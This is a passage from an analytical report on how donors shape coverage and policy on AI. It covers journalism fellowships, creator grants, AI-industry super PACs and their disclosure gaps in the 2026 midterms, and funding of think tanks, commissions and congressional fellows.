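Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which manages donations for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation placed one of its grants for the fellowship, worth $999,000, under "growing and empowering the community" of people who work on global catastrophic risks, according to a description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. The grant therefore had a purpose beyond helping newspapers, though this doesn't show that the foundation wanted any particular story. The Future of Life Institute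 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, writes that OpenAI was frustrated by the funding, not the reporting.

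Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that his organisation "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows, though they would not say so on the record. None of this is evidence that a donor changed the NBC story. But despite these safeguards, NBC didn't tell readers about an obvious conflict of interest until the subject of the article objected. Tani's employer, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

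The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also listed stories on deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres. This is weak evidence that funders influenced the coverage, because other reporters covered the same subjects that year and the newspaper did not compare the fellows with them. The newspaper also found some favourable stories, and acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers regardless of who pays the reporter.

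The newspaper's point about jobs is stronger. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow. If outside money protects the AI reporter while colleagues on other beats lose their jobs, donors have changed what the newsroom covers without editing any stories. Holman and Bruner described the same mechanism in medical research.

Tarbell steers the choice of subject more openly in its grants to established journalists, which run from $1,000 to $15,000. According to Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the grants support reporting on "current & future harms from frontier models" and on the inner workings of AI companies. A reporter with a good story about how AI could make medicines cheaper would have a harder time getting a grant. Tarbell also runs its own publication, Transformer, which is funded mostly by Coefficient Giving.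 In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer discloses this funding and promises independence from it. Readers can't check that promise, just as they can't check OpenAI's promise about TBPN, but Transformer's staff don't report to an executive who lobbies for the donor.

Some accusations against these donors go too far. The Washington Examiner mentions a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that later published an article in favour of letting people sue AI companies. The grant was for journalism on economic growth and related policies, and such an outlet might well have run the article without it.

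### Online video and documentaries

The Future of Life Institute pays people who already have a following to make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI risk. In September 2026, its *Digital Media Accelerator* gave priority to the industry's "race-to-replace", emerging harms and the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. Creators must disclose the support. The call for applications doesn't mention payment amounts or any right for the institute to see a video before it is published.

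This programme closely resembles the XPRIZE contest, except that its funder asks for alarm rather than optimism. Most applicants probably hold the required view already, so the money increases the number of videos without changing their message. Undecided creators face more pressure, because the institute especially favours people who will keep covering the subject. One reassuring episode might make their next grant less likely, and they can work that out without being told. The institute also recommended $250,000 for a project to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

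The feature documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas in 2026. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, told Focus Features that the project began the week after that film's success at the Oscars, when "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted him and his colleagues and told them that AI was coming fast. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who appears in the documentary, told Newsday that he hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change.

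The approach shows that people with a message had access to the film-makers, but it isn't evidence that they paid for the film or had any power over it. Altman and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei also appear in it, so the companies had a chance to give their side.

### How these arrangements compare with the military's

The US military is more open about its power over content than any of these funders. Its sample agreement is public, and requests under the Freedom of Information Act have uncovered some records of the changes officials wanted. The act does not apply to companies or private foundations, so if Google asked a director to soften an ending, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak or from someone involved.

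Google's contracts with film-makers, OpenAI's agreement with TBPN and any contracts Founders Films has signed are private, so it is not known how much control over content they give the three companies. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on TBPN, a talk show. Coefficient Giving's grant for the Tarbell fellowship was just under $1 million, but it helped place reporters in newsrooms with far larger audiences.

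| Arrangement | What the funder provides | Who can approve or stop content | What the audience learns | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military agreement | Equipment, locations, personnel and advice, with producers repaying extra costs | The Defense Department, for military scenes | A thank-you in the end credits | Rules, sample agreement and some internal documents |
| AI on Screen | Commissioning money, amount undisclosed | Unknown, private contracts | Google publicises its role | Google's announcements |
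| 100 Zeros | Production or marketing money, mostly undisclosed | Unknown, private contracts | A credit on *Cuckoo* | Press reports and the rules of the XPRIZE contest |
| TBPN | Purchase for a reported price above $100 million, plus running costs | The hosts, according to OpenAI, under a private clause | OpenAI announced the purchase | Simo's message and the broadcasts |
| Founders Films | Investors' money, which it was still raising in July 2025 | Unknown, despite the promise to artists | No released film as of July 2025 | Press account of the pitch deck |
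| Tarbell fellowships | Training and a stipend of up to $70,000 | The host newsroom's editors, according to Tarbell and the newsrooms | NBC disclosed the link after a complaint | Donors' names, some amounts and the published articles |
| Digital Media Accelerator | Grants to creators, amounts undisclosed | Unknown | Creators must disclose the support | Call for applications and the finished videos |

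## Political groups and paid influencers

Google and OpenAI can keep their media contracts private, but US election law requires some political groups to disclose their donors and how much each gave. Two networks of such groups fought over AI policy before the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Each also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy group that generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, has paid influencers to make videos.

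### From the donor to the viewer

Leading the Future, a super PAC, must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave it more than $200 in a year, and those reports are public. Build American AI must file an annual tax return that anyone can read, but the return doesn't name donors, so even a $1 million gift to the group may never become public.

Outsiders can trace some of the money that the super PAC Leading the Future gives to the nonprofit Build American AI. The super PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a $500,000 donation on 9 October 2025. Later that month, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. The $500,000 would not pay for that campaign, so Build American AI must have had other donors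 unless the super PAC later gave much more.

The nonprofit then hires a marketing agency, which recruits the influencers. The agency doesn't have to disclose its clients publicly. The nonprofit's tax return names its five highest-paid contractors above $100,000, which might include the agency, but the 2026 return isn't due until 2027, after the election. The return wouldn't list the influencers, because they are the agency's subcontractors.

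The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, expects paid endorsers to disclose the payment clearly. Its guidance concerns the marketing of products and services and may not cover a nonprofit's political message. Even a label that names Build American AI would not disclose the investor or his $1 million. Election rules would require the nonprofit to report the spending to the FEC if the video urged people to vote for or against a candidate, but a video about Chinese AI doesn't need to mention one.

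WIRED reported in 2026 that the influencer campaign offered $5,000 per video and supplied sample scripts about China. At that price, the $500,000 donation would buy 100 videos before the agency's fee, although there is no evidence that this donation paid for them. Companies also appeal to rivalry with China when they lobby, but legislators can see which company is making the argument.

Sample scripts are more direct evidence of influence over content than anything known about Google's films or the Tarbell fellowships. The campaign changes what an influencer publishes if she had no plans to discuss Chinese AI and reads out a version of the script. But if she was already worried about China and writes her own words, the campaign has mostly just picked someone who already agreed with it.

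### Hidden suppliers

Super PACs can also hide who receives their money. Leading the Future passes most of its funds to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. In May 2026 the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that both were concealing whom they really paid, which the law requires political committees to disclose. Each had sent more than 90% of its money to a different Delaware company. The two companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

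By late October the sums were much larger. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million for advert production, media placement and consulting. If either vendor had hired an influencer, the FEC reports would still show only the vendor.

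Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC can't currently settle whether they are because it doesn't have enough commissioners to act on complaints.

### Company money and personal money

Nearly all the money that Leading the Future reported for 2025 came from two pairs of donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The remaining $100,000 came from the AI search company Perplexity, the only AI developer in the filing that gave as a company. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026.

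OpenAI and Palantir have both denied providing corporate funding. Neither company appears in the 2025 filing, which is consistent with their denials, but the filing covers only the lead super PAC. Nobody outside Build American AI can check whether either company funded that nonprofit.

Critics and trackers often blur the distinction between companies and people connected to them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the election-spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, has a table of related companies that credits an AI company with $25 million, but that money appears to be the Brockmans' personal gifts. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the donors as including "the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir". The Palantir figure the network itself has named is Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder who now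 runs a venture capital firm, as the Brennan Center points out. Lonsdale isn't in the lead super PAC's 2025 report, though he may have given to another committee in the network or to a nonprofit.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accuses OpenAI of lying about its role in creating a super PAC that the company's president, Brockman, founded and funded. The case against OpenAI doesn't depend on the company itself having donated. Brockman's position gives him a stake in how governments regulate OpenAI, but that doesn't make every donation he makes an act of the company. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a stronger safety law while Brockman was funding a network that wants to override such laws. Brockman and the company may disagree, or OpenAI may benefit from having both positions represented.

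### Public First and Anthropic

Public First was founded in response to Leading the Future. Anthropic has given $40 million of company money to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. Public First Action passes money to three super PACs. FEC filings show $15.4 million for Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million for Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million for the bipartisan Public First PAC.

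Those filings list Public First Action as the donor of all $24.3 million, and the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose where it got the money. This makes the funding of Public First's super PACs harder to trace than that of their rival, whose filings list the people behind most of the rival's money. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action because Anthropic announced them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network, according to a July report by Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The gift was personal, like the Brockmans'.

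*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis in The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections. It is unclear whether this condition covers the whole $40 million. If it does, other donors, mostly unnamed, must have supplied the $24.3 million that reached the super PACs. If it covers only part, Anthropic's money may have paid for campaign adverts. Either way, the condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit can use Anthropic's gift for lobbying and public education and spend more of its other donations on elections.

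Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Public First as funded mainly by Anthropic and notes that critics suspect the company wants rules that would benefit its own business. The same complaint could apply to Leading the Future's investors, who would benefit from fewer rules.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $37.6 million to more than $140 million. Most of them are accurate counts of different things.

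The network's own figures are the highest. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting its nonprofits, and had $70 million in hand. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that FEC filings for the same period showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand. Gifts to the nonprofits could explain the $74 million difference in money raised, or the network could have counted pledges.

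Some evidence suggests that the network's earlier total included pledges. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said in April its total had passed $140 million, and that the lead super PAC alone had taken in $25 million since the new year. If none of that $25 million had been counted in the earlier figure, the total should have reached $150 million. The Brennan Center reports that the Brockmans committed $50 million, but the filings in Citation Needed's tracker show only $25 million from them.

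Koltai attributes the $125 million figure to FEC filings, but it matches the network's announcement, and the filings add up to much less. By Citation Needed's latest count, the super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that just over $20 million was left after the election. The other $23 million or so presumably went on staff, consultants, polling and donations to other groups.

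Reporting deadlines add to the confusion. Groups normally have 48 hours to report outside spending once it reaches $10,000, as PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains. During the final 20 days of a campaign, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Groups report donations much later, so in July Citation Needed's tracker showed that Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million.

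A group that forms late can use this gap to keep its donors' names from voters until after the election. Building the Future, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network, began running adverts in mid-October and spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed no donations to the group on 1 December, because the tracker's latest fundraising figures ran only to 30 September.

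Public First's latest spending total has to be estimated by subtraction, and comes to about $24 million. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million overall, including about $10 million on the general election, so roughly $28 million went on primaries. That leaves about $23 million for Public First, which had spent another $1.1 million by 26 October. The estimate is close to what Public First Action had given its super PACs, but it leaves out the final week.

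### What the advertisements said

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both adverts. Public First's groups also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, where one ran an advert for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four adverts mentions AI.

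The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that most adverts from the AI super PACs didn't explicitly mention the technology, while polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it and didn't want data centres nearby. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his primary. Many of the candidates did signal support for AI on their own websites, but presumably few voters read them.

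Viewers also can't tell from the groups' names what the groups want. Naming Defending Our Values or American Mission in an advert meets the sponsor's legal duty to identify itself, but it gives viewers no reason to think of AI, let alone of Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz.

An advert about MAGA can hardly change anyone's opinion of AI risk, but it can help elect somebody who will vote on AI bills. The candidate adverts therefore belong mostly with lobbying, as attempts to influence policymakers. Build American AI's issue adverts and influencer videos are the part of the network's work that could shape what the public thinks about AI, and much less is known about their funding.

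### What the money achieved

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran in a June Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, its entire opposition spending. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, or about $13 million if Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks is right.

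Leading the Future got the result it wanted when Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First had spent far more on the losing side. Bores argued to The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. He had a motive to say so after losing, but the claim is plausible because the spending exceeded $20 million in one primary.

Both networks then became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future made one large exception, spending $5.2 million to support Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

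A network that backs mostly safe candidates will win most of its races whether or not its adverts work. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, and ten of the 18 competitive races.

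Defeats are also hard to interpret. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. The industry's money didn't end that opposition, but nobody knows how strong it would have been without the adverts. Measuring their effect on individual viewers would take an experiment.

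One poll suggests that money from AI super PACs can hurt the candidates it is meant to help. It surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, commissioned the poll. The result also applies only to voters who know about the backing, and they were unlikely to learn about it from the adverts.

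OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He is probably right about the general election. It may be too early to judge the effect on Congress, where a member thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill can look up how much Leading the Future spent against Bores and quietly decide against it.

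## Think tanks, commissions and expert testimony

Members of Congress who want to write an AI bill need someone to explain the technology, but hardly any employ such a person. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI, though the Republican Nathaniel Moran was about to hire one. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the latest bill to revive it. For now, lawmakers depend heavily on outsiders, many of whom work at think tanks, organisations that research policy and try to influence it.

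### How a report reaches policymakers

A think tank analyst might write an eighty-page report arguing that the army should buy AI targeting software. Few officials will read the whole report, but more will see her quoted in a newspaper, hear her testify to a committee or meet her at a private workshop. She may later join the Pentagon and write the purchasing policy herself, or get a seat on a government commission.

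Responsible Statecraft (2020) traced the Pentagon's "Battle Force 2045" plan for a larger navy through three think tanks. The Hudson Institute did much of the work on it, the Pentagon previewed it at the RAND Corporation, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper released it at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

People also move between these institutions and government. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before becoming head of RAND. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. As head of RAND, Matheny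 had a motive to tell his staff that their work mattered, but he also knew the White House well enough to judge.

### Where a funder can act

A donor can influence a think tank's report on targeting software before the analyst starts writing, by choosing the question. An analyst asked whether the software would save soldiers' lives will write a different report than if she were asked how often it chooses the wrong building, even if she answers honestly. The donor can also pick an institute whose experts already favor the software. Once work begins, the donor may comment on the outline or draft, pay for a launch event and choose the speakers, and decide whether to fund the next project.

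Outsiders seldom see earlier versions of a published text, but the Human Rights Foundation describes one case in which the Center for American Progress softened a statement before publishing it. The earlier version called for the US government to impose specific punishments on Saudi Arabia. The published one recommended only that Washington "take additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Saudi partner, was among the centre's top donors. An editor might have softened the wording for many reasons, and the foundation itself allows that the link to UAE funding could be a coincidence.

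### The Think Tank Funding Tracker

The best public data on who funds American think tanks comes from the Think Tank Funding Tracker. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that also publishes Responsible Statecraft, maintains the tracker and updated it in March 2026. The 75 leading foreign-policy think tanks it covers received at least $7 million from Pentagon contractors and $25 million from foreign governments in 2024, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*.

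The Atlantic Council received the most from contractors, $2.53 million, followed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) with $1.42 million and the Aspen Institute with $625,000. Northrop Grumman gave more than any other contractor, $1.1 million. Canada gave the most of any foreign government, $4.4 million, and the UAE and Japan gave $3.1 million each.

All of these are minimum figures, for four reasons:

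- 30 of the 75 think tanks, or 40%, name no donors at all.
- Many of the others publish ranges, and the tracker counts the bottom of each range. A gift of "$250,001 to $500,000" counts as $250,001.
- The tracker uses only what think tanks disclose themselves, so it leaves out money that came to light through leaks or journalism.
- It looks for about 109 contractors, although the Pentagon has more than 10,000.

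The tracker also counts only money from contractors, foreign governments and the US government. It leaves out foundations that pay for research on AI risk and AI companies that aren't on its list of contractors, so it omits some of the most important money in AI policy.

The new totals don't show that contractors are giving much more. For the tracker's first edition, which covered 50 think tanks, *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (Moore, 2025) reported $34.7 million from contractors between 2019 and 2023, or $6.9 million a year. The annual figure stayed about the same after the tracker added 25 institutions and a new year of data.

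Quincy promotes military restraint, so it has a stake in how people read these numbers. Its press release suggested that the funding might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran in February 2026. The tracker can't support that explanation for three of the institutes that the release names as supporters of the war, because they disclose nothing. Failing to disclose donors doesn't prove that a think tank takes contractors' money, either. The America First Policy Institute names no donors but told Responsible Statecraft that it accepts nothing from corporations or governments.

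### Egeland and Pelopidas on nuclear weapons

The tracker records payments but not their effects. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, investigated those effects in the field of nuclear weapons. Their study, *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), combines a survey of think tanks' donor lists with interviews.

They started with the University of Pennsylvania's 2017 ranking and took the top 40 think tanks in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence. Many were on both lists, which left 53. They dropped seven whose funding they could not establish and one, Transparency International, whose subject was too narrow. Most of the remaining 45 were in Europe and the United States, with others in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

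Egeland and Pelopidas then looked for donations from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from 39 governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, including every member of NATO. They found that 58% of the think tanks received money from these companies, 91% from these governments and 56% from both. Lockheed Martin funded 14 of the 45 think tanks.

They conclude that all 45 think tanks took money from one source or the other, but their percentages account for only 42 of them (93%). The other three may be government institutes, since nine in the sample were part of a government or had formal ties to one. The conclusion also depends on a broad definition, under which a grant from Canada's foreign ministry counts even if the think tank spent it on something unrelated to nuclear weapons.

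The interviews, held in 2020 and 2021, were with nine current or former think-tank staff and four people who managed grants. Two of the grant managers had worked for governments, one for a defence contractor and one for a foundation. The interviews suggested that money affects research in three ways.

Censorship was rare. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, and said the director had done so under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed when a government withdrew funding, and was sure the government did so because the think tank had criticised nuclear deterrence.

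All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to self-censorship, and all nine considered it a problem for the field. One analyst, asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, answered "all the time". The contractor's grant manager said the company hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests, and added, "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce."

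Egeland and Pelopidas considered the third mechanism, filtering, the most important. Funders decide which questions and which groups of experts get money, which creates a selection effect across the whole field. Analysts who defend nuclear deterrence may believe what they write and still owe their jobs to donors who agree with them.

Thirteen interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees by asking earlier ones for names, and people with a grievance may recommend others who share it. The accounts are anonymous, so the funders accused in them can't reply. Egeland and Pelopidas couldn't compare funded think tanks with unfunded ones because they found practically no unfunded ones. They also didn't test whether institutes with more contractor money published friendlier reports.

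Egeland and Pelopidas claim only to have shown that funding plausibly narrows the debate. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they added that they value the work of many of these think tanks and that close relations with governments can even help an analyst. Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from both the nuclear industry and anti-nuclear campaigners.

### What carries over to AI

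The same mechanisms probably apply to AI, partly because some of the same institutions are involved. RAND, CNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) all work on both nuclear weapons and AI, and an analyst who needs a grant renewed has the same reason to be careful when writing about either.

Funding may not bias analysis of AI policy in the same direction as analysis of nuclear policy. The interviewees said that in nuclear policy, funding for disarmament is tiny compared with funding from those who want to keep the weapons. In AI policy, some of the largest grants come from a foundation that fears catastrophe, while technology companies and defence contractors have different and sometimes conflicting aims. A report on AI risk that drives away one of an analyst's donors might therefore attract another.

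Military AI looks more like nuclear weapons in that contractors want to sell it and armed forces want to buy it, so a dozen donors from these groups may have similar views. AI researchers can also depend on companies for access to models and data, which donor lists would not show.

### The AI commission and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to review the technology and advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The other commissioners included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that these companies regularly compete for defence contracts. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged much higher government spending on AI and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

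These companies had a stake in the advice, and their executives helped shape it. But a commission with no one from the industry would have known less about AI, and the Pentagon's own officials wanted AI without Google's urging.

The commission closed all its plenary and working-group meetings to the public for its first year, and EPIC sued for access to its meetings and records. The lawsuit produced emails showing Schmidt's close relations with members of Congress, and revealed that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long. Such forms are usually a dozen pages at most, according to EPIC (2021).

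Schmidt's investments gave him conflicting incentives. EPIC pointed to reporting on his role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sells AI to the Pentagon and could gain from alarm about China. But in 2019, while he was chairing the commission and warning about Chinese AI, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund with links to China's AI industry, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. If anything, that investment gave him a reason to play down the danger. A 38-page list of interests can therefore reveal an adviser's conflicts without showing how they influenced his advice.

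In October 2021 Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue making recommendations on AI and national security. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who had served on the commission, joined the board. SCSP discloses in its announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), that it is a subsidiary of a Schmidt foundation. But as a private body it has no duty to release its emails, so a lawsuit like EPIC's would fail.

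Schmidt has kept his access to Congress, appearing as a House witness in March 2023 and again in April 2025. For the first hearing, the committee received a biography headed *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023). It is hard to say how far the project itself changed anyone's mind. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary of the project's May 2024 report on competitiveness, suggests that mainstream security experts in Washington were already moving in a similar direction.

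### Defence money and military technology

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) testified to Congress in 2021 in favour of more money for advanced battlefield technology, and had received at least $1.1 million from the Pentagon. The Intercept, which reported this, asked CNAS which of its projects the Pentagon supported. A spokesman said CNAS keeps complete intellectual independence and lists government funding on its website, but did not answer the question.

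The same article describes a less visible way for defence money to reach a think tank, through a subcontract. In 2018 the contractor Alion Science and Technology won a $769 million government contract for intelligence and technology to support troops. CSIS received just under $1 million of it as a subcontractor, for five projects on subjects such as Russian decision-making and Arctic security. CSIS had recently published reports on the military's role in the Arctic and on Chinese influence in Africa, and neither mentioned Alion. CSIS may have failed to disclose Alion's funding, or other donors may have paid for those reports. Readers could not tell which, because CSIS didn't say what the Alion money had produced.

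Donors' interests and a think tank's conclusions overlap more clearly on missile defence. In October 2025 CSIS published a brief praising Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. Five companies eligible for Golden Dome contracts each gave CSIS at least $250,000 in a single year, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The companies had good reason to want the brief, but an expert on missile defence may well have supported it for their whole career, and the article offers no evidence that a donor saw the text before it was published.

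### Philanthropists and AI risk

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has spent far more on some AI think tanks than any contractor in Quincy's data has. It gave CSET $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, almost all of its funding. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. It also made several grants to CNAS, including one for the work of researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. These figures come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

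Critics told Politico that this money draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also thought a licensing law would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive had married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

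These ties make the financial motive look stronger than it is. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In June 2023, when some researchers with Open Philanthropy grants were recommending licences for AI, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A sincere fear of catastrophe explains the grants at least as well as financial interest does. But sincere donors can influence which subjects get studied as much as selfish ones can, so Raji's complaint about neglected subjects doesn't depend on Moskovitz owning shares in an AI company.

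### Two papers and their funders

In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 from the UAE for a study of drone exports. Its chief executive, Michèle Flournoy, emailed the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked "whether this is what you had in mind". The ambassador praised the finished study and predicted that it would "help push the debate in the right direction". CNAS then published a report suggesting that American reluctance to supply drones drives countries to buy from China, and gave the UAE as an example. The Intercept uncovered the exchange, and Responsible Statecraft recounts it.

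In the second paper, from April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott proposed licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. RAND received Open Philanthropy's grant for research on AI risk that month. Alstott told recipients that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional aides, that it was "not a RAND report", and that they should keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it wasn't final, and that the foundation's money had not influenced its recommendations.

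Both papers suited their funders, though one favoured spreading a technology and the other restricting it. The evidence that the funder influenced the paper is stronger for CNAS. The UAE paid for that study specifically, had a direct interest in buying drones, and saw the proposal before the work was complete. Nobody has reported that Open Philanthropy saw Alstott's proposal in advance. He probably needed no persuading, because the foundation supports the effective altruism movement and he was a well-known member of it.

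Alstott's paper was also less open than CNAS's report. CNAS published its report, so anyone who disagreed could answer it. Aides who were about to draft AI laws could read Alstott's licensing plan months before its critics knew it existed.

### Fellows in congressional offices

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of experts who work inside the government as fellows. In 2022 Open Philanthropy announced the first 15 fellows of a programme for people working on AI or biosecurity, and set aside nearly $3 million for them. The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

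By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for the three senators who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the licensing plan. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest and argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their backers have a stake.

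Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, doesn't direct fellows to particular offices and doesn't screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Even without screening, people who worry about catastrophe were presumably more likely to apply.

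The senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and no one has publicly identified a clause that a fellow added to a bill. Still, a fellow who summarises proposals for a busy senator can influence the outcome by leaving one out.

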